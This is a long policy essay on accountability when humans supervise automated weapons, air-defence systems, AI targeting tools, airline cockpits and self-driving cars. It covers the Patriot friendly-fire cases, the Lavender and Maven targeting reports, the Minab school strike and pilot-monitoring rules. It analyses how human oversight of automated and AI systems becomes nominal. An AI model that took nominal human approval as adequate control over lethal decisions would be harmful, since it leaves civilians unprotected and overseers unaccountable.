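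The Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or against a school that is not a military objective. It is also a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The statute generally requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as the children's deaths, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The captain meant to destroy a rocket launcher, so the prosecution would probably fail.

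The prosecution might still fail even if the captain had read a test report showing that the drone confuses pipes with launchers one time in twenty, because knowing of a risk falls short of knowing that the drone will hit a school. Some courts have required less. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, held that wilful attacks on civilians include reckless ones, though not negligent ones. A court that followed *Galić* would be more likely to convict a captain who knew of the flaw and had seen the building works on a map. An engineer who carelessly left pipes out of the tests would be harder to convict than the captain.

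**The colonel.** A commander can be criminally liable for crimes that subordinates commit, even without ordering them. The prosecution has to prove several things under the Rome Statute:

- The commander had effective command or authority, and control, over the people who committed the crime.
- The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
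- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.
- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

"Should have known" refers to crimes by subordinates, and here there may be no crime. The captain lacked the necessary intent, and a drone cannot commit a war crime. Without a crime, command responsibility does not apply, however badly the colonel supervised the use of the drone.

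Suppose the army investigates, finds the problem with the pipes and tells both officers. A month later, the captain sends an unmodified drone over another school with pipes in its yard. The captain can no longer claim not to have known about the problem, and might be aware that a strike on the school will follow in the ordinary course of events. If the captain has committed a crime and the colonel could have stopped the mission, the colonel may be liable too. A strike on the second school is therefore much easier to prosecute than the strike on the first. This makes the draft's requirement for effective investigation and reporting of incidents more important than it looks.

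An army can also punish carelessness under its own military law, for instance as dereliction of duty. The United States, Russia, China and Israel do not belong to the International Criminal Court, although it can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory.

None of the competing phrases would change what a prosecutor has to prove about the captain's mind. A binding treaty could have a larger effect on the state's responsibility. If it required a time limit on every mission and the army had set none, a claimant could rely on that breach without first proving that the attack on the school was unlawful.

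Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The school example supports part of that claim, since a captain who cannot understand the drone can neither foresee nor properly explain what it does. But a captain who has excellent control and makes a careless mistake also escapes conviction for a war crime. Better control would help investigators get an explanation but would not by itself make anyone criminally liable.

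### Borrowing the word "commander"

In a policy note for a commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up, Kgomosotho warns against using legal terms such as "commander" and "command responsibility" in ways that depart from international criminal law. New vocabulary can change how states understand their obligations, even if they never agreed to a change.

In the school case, a policy that names a "responsible commander" for every autonomous weapon might appear to make the colonel liable for whatever the drone does, which goes well beyond present law. The policy could also have the opposite effect if a state gave that title to an officer with no effective control over the unit and then presented the officer as the person to blame. "Control" also has two meanings here. Command responsibility depends on control over people, whereas the Geneva phrases concern control over a weapon,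 and a colonel might have one without the other.

The December draft requires states to ensure individual accountability, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control". This wording can be read as a rule about how armies organize themselves, and it creates no new crime. A sentence confirming that existing command responsibility is unchanged would remove much of the doubt.

Kgomosotho makes a similar objection to "unintended engagements", a term used in both the US directive and the December draft. He argues that most if not all such engagements would be indiscriminate attacks, which the law prohibits outright, so promising to minimise them makes them seem inevitable instead of unlawful. "Most if not all" is too strong, because a well-tested weapon aimed at a real military target can still go wrong without anyone breaking the law. But he is right to worry about the label,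 because an army that calls the strike on the school an "unintended engagement" is making a claim about the captain's intent before anyone has investigated it.

### Did "meaningful" block the treaty?

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames the word "meaningful" for a major part of the deadlock. Some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who wrote part of the targeting software years earlier. He also finds the word too passive, since an army could install a kill switch and appoint a responsible officer without obliging anyone to pay attention.

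He proposes "mindful human control", under which the user is present, conscious and undistracted. After a harmful strike, investigators would ask whether the user was attentive and whether he or she trusted the AI uncritically. The weapon's interface might make users check other sources for signs of civilians before they could approve an attack.

These are useful questions for an investigator, but they focus on the user. An operator with twenty seconds for each target will look inattentive even if a superior set that pace. Holland Michel wants mindfulness to slow decisions down, which would put some of the burden on superiors. If investigators applied the test only to the operator, they could create a moral crumple zone.

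Human Rights Watch had taken a different view of the terminology a few months earlier. It was willing to accept either "meaningful human control" or the "context-appropriate" phrase, because "the characterization is more important than the specific term". The course of the talks also counts against Holland Michel's diagnosis. The December draft did not contain the word "meaningful", and the states still could not agree on a treaty. Vagueness was not the main obstacle at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, even if "context-appropriate" is just as vague, as he could argue.

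Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at the UN talks. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

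Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the last night. Løvold supports a treaty and is openly frustrated with the result. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text on the screen was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had gone, and the states had settled on this:

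> "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to do so. Its members have put off deciding until after the drafting whether the result will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Russia and the United States can veto binding rules. Løvold blames this on the postponement, but the consensus rule would have given them a veto even if the mandate had used the word "negotiate".

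## Patriot crews and AI target reviewers: how military supervisors work

The US directive and the Geneva drafts give little detail about what a supervisor does during an attack. The work of air-defence crews and intelligence staff provides better evidence. Air-defence crews are on the loop when they monitor weapons that can fire by default, and intelligence staff are in the loop when they approve targets that software recommends. Critics have called the oversight nominal in both jobs.

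### A weapon with two defaults

The US Army has used the Patriot system since 1984 to shoot down aircraft and, later, ballistic missiles. Its radar detects objects and its software classifies them. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. A mistaken classification can therefore look just like a correct one.

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot does not fire until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls semi-automatic mode in-the-loop control and automatic mode on-the-loop control. He is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory and has worked with the system for more than 35 years.

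Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, where misidentification is more likely. The Army's first instructions therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. The apparent success led the Army to trust the automatic mode. Hawley argued for caution in 1992 and, by his own account, "got nowhere". The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

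### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that had just begun its descent towards a base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. It had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

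The British inquiry found many contributory factors, listed in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq, and were broad enough to match a descending Tornado. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second kind of identification query, which coalition aircraft also used. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

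The crew's own check got no reply, but this added little to what the symbol on the screen already showed, because the software counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. Waiting would have been more useful, since the inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

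It isn't certain that this crew was on the loop. In the British account, the crew decided whether to engage and then launched the missile, which sounds more like approval than monitoring. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, described the Army's use of the Patriot in the war as "largely automatic", and Hawley traces both of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Either way, the crew could have prevented the shot but had very little reason to.

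### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone made the launcher ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their ship from central Iraq. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, later found that one battery had mistaken a jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards the battery. The matching reports made everyone more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles to be launched, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan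 White, died.

In Hawley's account, nobody meant to order a launch. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure. He also thinks radar interference had produced a false track, so the Patriot missile had no ballistic missile to intercept and homed in on the jet instead.

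In CENTCOM's version, a command centre decided to fire, whereas in Hawley's, an officer removed the last obstacle to a weapon already set to fire. By Baum and Laux's test, the tactical director was a gate, because no missile could leave a launcher on standby. The commanders had in effect put a person back in the loop, but that person allowed the launch without realizing what the order would do.

### Who answered for the two incidents

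CENTCOM's investigators found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. They found no negligence, and no one had faced charges or discipline by May 2004, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The tactical director in the F/A-18 case came closer to punishment. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended that a general reprimand the director for failing to abort the missile after launch. The board thought there had been enough evidence to abort it. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In December 2004 a CENTCOM spokeswoman said that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

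So the operators did not become a moral crumple zone, at least officially. But neither announcement mentioned any penalty for the people who wrote the classification criteria or planned the training, although the inquiries had faulted both the criteria and the training. Hawley (2007) records in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the Army board called the Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The board also criticized the training for drilling routines instead of judgment. Hawley warned against blaming operators too much for problems that designers, trainers and commanders had created years earlier.

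Trust in the system seemed reasonable partly because crews would rarely have seen a dangerous mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. However, American Patriot units engaged only 11 objects, and two of those were friendly aircraft. Once the system had reported a missile and the crew was about to fire, the risk of error was therefore far higher than crews would have expected from everyday experience. The British inquiry found that training had not concentrated on false alarms.

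The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Air Force had already gone further during the war, when it responded to the second incident by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission, though luckily no more missiles came. He accepts that a large missile attack may require automatic fire, and that a supervisor who intervenes too much can also be dangerous.

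The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests that departed from the script. Hawley has an interest in showing that his 1992 warning was right, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that training crews to trust the system was a problem.

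Policy wording had little effect on this. Hawley writes that for about 20 years the rules had required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it. Developers and commanders said they met the requirement even when human control amounted to little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

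### Air defence beyond the Patriot

The same shift took place in other countries' weapons. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and studied four that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. As machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with what Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

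They argue that an operator needs to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all of these, and an abort button would not have made up for that.

Bode and Watts chose their four cases because they were failures, so the cases can't show how often supervisors catch mistakes. In one case, the crew of the USS Vincennes paid too little attention to the machine. In 1988 they shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending, while the ship's system showed it climbing, so a rule that operators should be more sceptical of automation would not have saved the aircraft.

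Commanders sometimes lose their jobs over such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet after its crew mistook friendly aircraft for anti-ship missiles. The Navy relieved the ship's captain the next month and declined to say what else it had done to hold people accountable, according to Marine Corps Times (2025).

Penalties also affect whether a monitor will intervene. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* warns that people will hesitate to overrule a machine they believe is usually better than they are. It also proposes holding them responsible for overriding it wrongly, unless the circumstances justified the decision. That could make them hesitate more. The crew that shot down the Tornado fired within the rules and faced no penalty, so if a mistaken override might bring one, letting the system fire is safer for the crew.

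### Lavender and the 20-second check

Target reviewers have a different job, because the software usually only recommends targets. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighters in Gaza. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army began to rely on it widely after a check of a sample found it right about 90% of the time.

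These officers said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a junior suspect before authorizing a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. One said he had contributed nothing beyond a "stamp of approval".

If that is accurate, the check could catch only a small share of the errors. It would stop a strike on a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not on any man marked by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

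The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said the result is not a list of people the army may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's own directives.

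The two sides contradict each other about what Lavender is. In a February 2023 talk, which *The Guardian* reported on in April 2024, an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members from data about known ones, though he also said that people made the decisions. His description makes the military's denial harder to accept.

The conflict over the reviewers' work is less direct, because the military described what analysts must do, while Abraham's sources described what they say analysts did. An analyst can have a duty to examine every target independently and still spend 20 seconds on one. Records of how long reviewers took and how many names they rejected would show which description was closer to the truth, but the military has not published them. There is also no publicly known disciplinary case over a strike that Lavender recommended. The 20-second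 check therefore remains an allegation, though a detailed one from several people who say they took part.

### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven, a Palantir product, combines intelligence from many sources. According to The Decoder, it included Anthropic's Claude model, which suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign. Directive 3000.09 may not cover such software.

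Officials described a person as being in the loop. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He added that AI tools could turn work that had taken hours or even days "into seconds" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither remark shows how long a reviewer had for the final decision. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, and planners may have prepared some of the targets earlier.

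On the first morning of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing mostly children. A UN mission counted 157 dead, while Iranian state media put the number at 182.

There is strong evidence that the missile was American. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, as ProPublica reported. President Trump had said the previous day, without giving evidence, that Iran was responsible. An unnamed official told NPR that a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation (Michigan Public, 2026).

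The most likely explanation begins with old information. US forces believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to sources quoted by Egypt Independent. Years before the strike, an analyst had noticed changes there. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report, investigators identified two main failures: people missed the analyst's note, and the military's intelligence systems did not exchange information.

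AI's part in the strike is less clear. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people were at fault. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources, who included officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with old intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, repeats this list, but its headline mentions only AI.

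The March and September reports may be compatible. If people failed to correct the site's record, Maven could have recommended the site based on that record, and a reviewer could have approved the recommendation without looking for newer evidence. That sequence fits the reporting, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software may well have improved since, and the figures concern recognizing objects, whereas the mistake at Minab was about what a building was for. But they illustrate the problem with deferring to the software, because a reviewer who accepts every recommendation adds none of an analyst's extra accuracy.

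On 16 September, witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. Critics there warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The warning concerned the process and was not a finding about what happened at Minab.

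The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike the school. EconoTimes noted that the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry left AI's role unresolved. Even if Petraeus is right, his statement doesn't show what the person who approved the strike knew about the building.

### Accountability for Minab

Investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the release was delayed for further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In July, the Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school.

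By September CENTCOM had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, but the military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). More software might help with an outdated record by comparing a long list of targets with recent images, but it also gives reviewers another machine's output to trust.

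The UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but convicting a commander under command responsibility would still require proof that a subordinate had committed a crime. No dismissal, reprimand or prosecution over Minab appears to have become public by early December 2026.

The lack of consequences may have little to do with AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. The first hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the second killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". The military disciplined 16 people over the first strike, without criminal charges, and nobody over the second. Neither strike is known to have depended on an AI recommendation,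 so adding a human approver to an AI system only restores the earlier level of accountability, which was often weak.

### Whether approvers had more influence than monitors

On paper, the approvers had more, because they could prevent a strike by doing nothing.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, three times as long as the check that Abraham's sources described. But the crew believed that a missile was about to hit it, and people could have died if it had waited. Someone reviewing a school building as a target faces no deadline of that kind. The pace of target review depends largely on how many strikes commanders want, so they can give reviewers more time by accepting fewer strikes. A Patriot commander facing a real missile attack can do much less to give a crew more time.

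Approvers also had potentially better access to information than the Patriot crew, who had a symbol, an unanswered query and a poor radio link. Given enough time and connected systems, someone reviewing the Minab target might have asked for a recent satellite image or found the analyst's note. Approvers therefore had more power, but may not have used it. The commanders and officials who controlled the workload and the data were best placed to make that power usable.

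The approvers' effect in practice is harder to establish. The best evidence would be the share of recommended targets they rejected and how often those rejections were right. Neither Israel nor the United States has published these figures, although similar counts exist for doctors who review insurance claims.

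## Airline cockpits: renaming the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring"

An airliner normally has two pilots at the controls, one flying and the other checking. US manuals called the second one the "pilot not flying" until the early 2000s, when the FAA and many airlines switched to "pilot monitoring". Because the aircraft stayed the same when the name changed, the cockpit is a good place to look for an effect of the name. Researchers have also sat behind crews and counted the errors they missed, and we lack this kind of evidence for target reviewers.

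### Two pilots, one flight path

The pilot flying controls where the aircraft goes, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and the other pilot, and usually handles the radio. Captains and first officers each do both jobs, so a pilot's role on a given flight does not indicate rank.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) describes how two pilots handle a simple turn. Air traffic control gives the crew a new heading, and the pilot monitoring reads it back over the radio. The pilot flying sets the heading with a knob and selects the autopilot mode to follow it. Both pilots then check the number, the mode display and whether the aircraft turns. With the autopilot off, the pilot monitoring sets the knob and the pilot flying turns the aircraft, but both make the same checks.

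The pilot monitoring is mostly on the loop, since the aircraft carries on unless he or she objects. While the autopilot is engaged, the pilot flying is on the loop too. The guide came from a working group of airlines, unions, manufacturers and government agencies. The group criticized both current titles because they suggest that only one pilot monitors. It considered "pilot A" and "pilot B", which do not describe the job, and "pilot controlling flight path", which was too complicated. It kept the existing titles and left the search for better ones to others.

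### What came with the name

The FAA made the change in a 2003 advisory circular, *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers*, which replaced a version from 2000. Advisory circulars recommend practices to airlines without binding them. The FAA reasoned that it makes more sense to describe pilots by what they do than what they don't do. It also said that studies, accident data and pilots' own experience all showed the second pilot's "vital role" as a monitor. Several airlines had already adopted the new term.

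The new circular had an appendix on monitoring. In it, the FAA observed that manuals often spelled out the second pilot's other jobs, such as paperwork, passenger announcements and operating the landing gear, but seldom defined the monitoring. A pilot could do everything on the list without watching the aircraft. The appendix offered sample procedures that airlines could adopt:

- The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and the actions of the pilot flying, who must also monitor however much automation is in use.
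- Both pilots concentrate on levelling off during the last 1,000 feet of a climb or descent, though one may include a lookout for traffic in clear weather.
- Both have the airport chart out while taxiing, so that the second pilot can follow the route.
- A pilot who changes the automated flight settings confirms the entry with the other pilot, activates it, monitors the result and intervenes if necessary.

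The FAA also wanted airlines to remove tasks that interfered with monitoring. One airline had required a passenger announcement at 10,000 feet, just when new altitude instructions were likely. It dropped the announcement to keep both pilots "in the loop", meaning aware of what was happening. Another found that a routine radio call after landing had led to aircraft entering runways by mistake, because the first officer was busy with the call while the captain taxied. Moving that call would have helped regardless of the first officer's title.

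Clear definitions and teaching material were slow to follow the new name. In late 2015, 12 years after the renaming, the FAA issued a safety alert because airlines' manuals "do not always clearly define" the two roles (AIN, *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles*, 2015). The following year, an advisory committee on airline training wrote in the FAA's *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-4* that material to help airlines teach the monitoring role had emerged "only recently".

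The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) added the role to the circular's title and gave much more detail about speaking up. For example, if the aircraft is slightly too high on its approach, the pilot monitoring calls "1-dot high", and the pilot flying should answer "correcting" and return to the right path. If two calls in a row get no response and safety requires it, the pilot monitoring takes control and abandons the landing, provided the airline's procedures allow this. The FAA recommended that pilots practise such interventions in training. The rule about two unanswered calls gives a first officer guidance the job title does not on when to take the controls from a captain.

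### Whether monitoring improved

No study appears to isolate the effect of the new name. That would require comparing crews who received only the new title with similar crews who kept the old one. Airlines instead changed titles, manuals and training in various combinations. The Flight Safety Foundation called the new title a significant improvement, but concluded from the data that the renaming and the rewritten manuals together had "not been sufficient".

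Accident investigations support the second judgment. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part, and found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 31. Similar failures continued after the renaming. In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop lost 50 knots of airspeed in 22 seconds near Buffalo, New York, and neither pilot recognized it. The aircraft stalled and crashed into a house, killing 50 people. The NTSB found that Colgan had mentioned monitoring in its guidance and assessed it in the simulator, but had not specifically trained pilots to do it.

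In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit a seawall. Three people died and 187 were injured, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots switched off system that might have averted crash* (2014). The NTSB found that the crew had not monitored the airspeed adequately, partly because of fatigue and reliance on automation. The FAA wrote its circular mainly for US carriers and Asiana is South Korean, so Colgan is the better test of what the circular achieved.

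These crashes show that monitoring failures continued after the name changed, but not whether they became less common. The guide gives no later count comparable to the NTSB's 31 out of 37. Airline accidents had become rarer by 2014, but better aircraft and air traffic control could explain that as easily as better monitoring.

For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman observed 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from a spare cockpit seat and recorded every departure from procedure, however small. There were 899, about 15 per flight. The crews caught and then corrected or discussed only 18% of them. They caught 35% of errors in flying and operating the aircraft, their best rate, but only 6% of lapses in monitoring.

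More than half of those monitoring lapses were late or missing callouts, most often the one due 1,000 feet before levelling off. This usually did no harm, because the autopilot levelled the aircraft anyway. Dismukes and Berman assessed consequences for roughly half of the flights, and 89% of all the deviations on those flights had no visible result. But monitoring pilots also left out callouts on 11 approaches that were outside the limits for a stable landing.

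An earlier observation programme, published in 1999, had found crews catching 36% of errors. Dismukes and Berman deliberately included trivial deviations, which crews have less reason to correct, and they think most earlier programmes probably did not. The difference between the two results therefore does not show that monitoring got worse after the renaming.

Dismukes and Berman found that pilots who shared the monitoring title did not monitor equally. Captains in that role caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1%. They suggest that a first officer may hesitate to keep pointing out small mistakes for fear of creating a tense cockpit. Captains also tend to have more experience, which might explain some of the gap.

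A larger set of observations covers more than 15,000 flights worldwide in the decade before the guide appeared. On average, observers rated 22% of crews "poor" or "marginal" at monitoring and cross-checking. Crews rated "poor" before take-off mishandled an average of 2.1 errors per flight, compared with 0.7 for those rated "good". The Flight Safety Foundation cautions that this is a correlation, since tiredness or overwork could cause both the weak monitoring and the errors.

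Monitoring is difficult partly because a pilot who stops paying attention usually gets no warning. A pilot who flies badly feels the aircraft respond, but if a pilot forgets to check the altitude, the autopilot will probably level off correctly anyway and the missed check will go unnoticed. Even looking at the right instrument may not be enough. In a simulator experiment described in the guide, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked pilots' eyes and showed them a false autopilot mode during a climb. About two-thirds looked directly at the display, but none reported the error, although the experimenters had told them to report anything unusual. Calling these pilots monitors would not have solved that problem.

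### Who answers for a missed error

The pilot in command, normally the captain, has final authority whether flying or monitoring. US airline regulations (eCFR) give that person "full control and authority in the operation of the aircraft, without limitation" over the other crew members and their duties. The FAA last amended this rule in 1996, so the renaming did not change it. Speciale and Venhuizen explain in *The Pilot in Command and the FARs* that the pilot in command is also "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation.

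On the Asiana flight, a trainee captain was flying, and the pilot monitoring was an instructor who was also the pilot in command, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The instructor had the authority to correct the approach, so a first officer's difficulty in challenging a superior does not explain his failure.

The NTSB listed the instructor's inadequate supervision as a contributing cause, along with the trainee's lack of preparation for visual approaches, the crew's fatigue, and the poor explanation of the automation in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. It sent recommendations to the FAA, Boeing and Asiana, including one that Asiana change how it qualified instructors. The main finding was still that the crew mismanaged the approach, but the investigators did not attribute the crash to the two pilots alone, whereas early coverage of Three Mile Island largely attributed that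 accident to its operators alone.

Employers' treatment of monitors is harder to document. In 2013 the working group analysed 188 reports of monitoring errors that pilots at one major US airline had submitted to its safety programme. The pilot monitoring eventually noticed the problem in a third of the incidents, and air traffic control in another third. Such programmes generally protect people who report honest mistakes, because the airline wants to learn about errors that nobody else saw. The Flight Safety Foundation found that airlines had not trained or evaluated monitoring as thoroughly as other procedures, and urged them to ask how often they rated a pilot unsatisfactory for poor monitoring. It gave no figures for dismissals or other discipline.

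Licence cases show more clearly how a particular pilot is held responsible. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, and the pilot can appeal to the NTSB and then to a federal court. In *Curtis Kekoa, Jr. v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1994), which concerned a Boeing 727 that took off from Denver without clearance, the court set out the defence of reasonable reliance, under which a pilot can avoid responsibility for a violation by showing that he or she reasonably relied on another crew member to perform an assigned duty.

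The defence often depends on whose job the task was. In *Wayne C. Nutsch v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1995), the pilot flying had wrongly set the altitude alert, which warns the crew as they approach their assigned altitude. The court still upheld the finding that setting it was the responsibility of the other pilot, Nutsch. He was not excused by being the "non-flying pilot", a title the FAA changed eight years later.

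A pilot in command cannot avoid responsibility simply by blaming a colleague. The NTSB upheld a 30-day suspension for a pilot who entered restricted airspace near Washington in 2005 and argued that he had relied on someone else. Shackelford's *ATP's Certificate Suspended for ADIZ Violation Despite Reasonable Reliance Defense*, which appears to describe the same case, notes that the pilot knew the restricted zone was nearby but never asked his co-pilot whether they were complying with the rules.

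The new name identified monitoring as the second pilot's main job, which gave airlines a duty to write down and trainers something to teach. The captain kept final authority, and the second pilot could already be held responsible under the old name. Monitoring became a binding duty only under a separate rule, which the FAA issued in November 2013 and airlines had to comply with by March 2019. Under that rule, a pilot who is at the controls but not flying must carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). A pilot who skips a callout listed there may therefore break federal law as well as company procedure. It is much harder to show that a silent pilot broke the rule if the manual is vague about monitoring, as the FAA still found some manuals to be in 2017.

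## Automated cars: safety driver, supervised driver and user-in-charge

Unlike an airline pilot, someone who monitors an automated car usually has neither years of training nor a colleague in the next seat. Developers call the person in a test car a safety driver, Tesla asks its customers to supervise the car, and a British statute has created the "user-in-charge", who doesn't have to watch the road. Of the three, only the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives.

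Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which covers the Tesla systems in this section, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road all the time. From Level 3 upwards, the system handles the whole driving task while it is on, although a Level 3 car can prompt a person to take over. Uber's test car was meant to reach Level 4 on a route the company had mapped in advance, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

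### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, whose title at Uber was "vehicle operator", was in the driver's seat.

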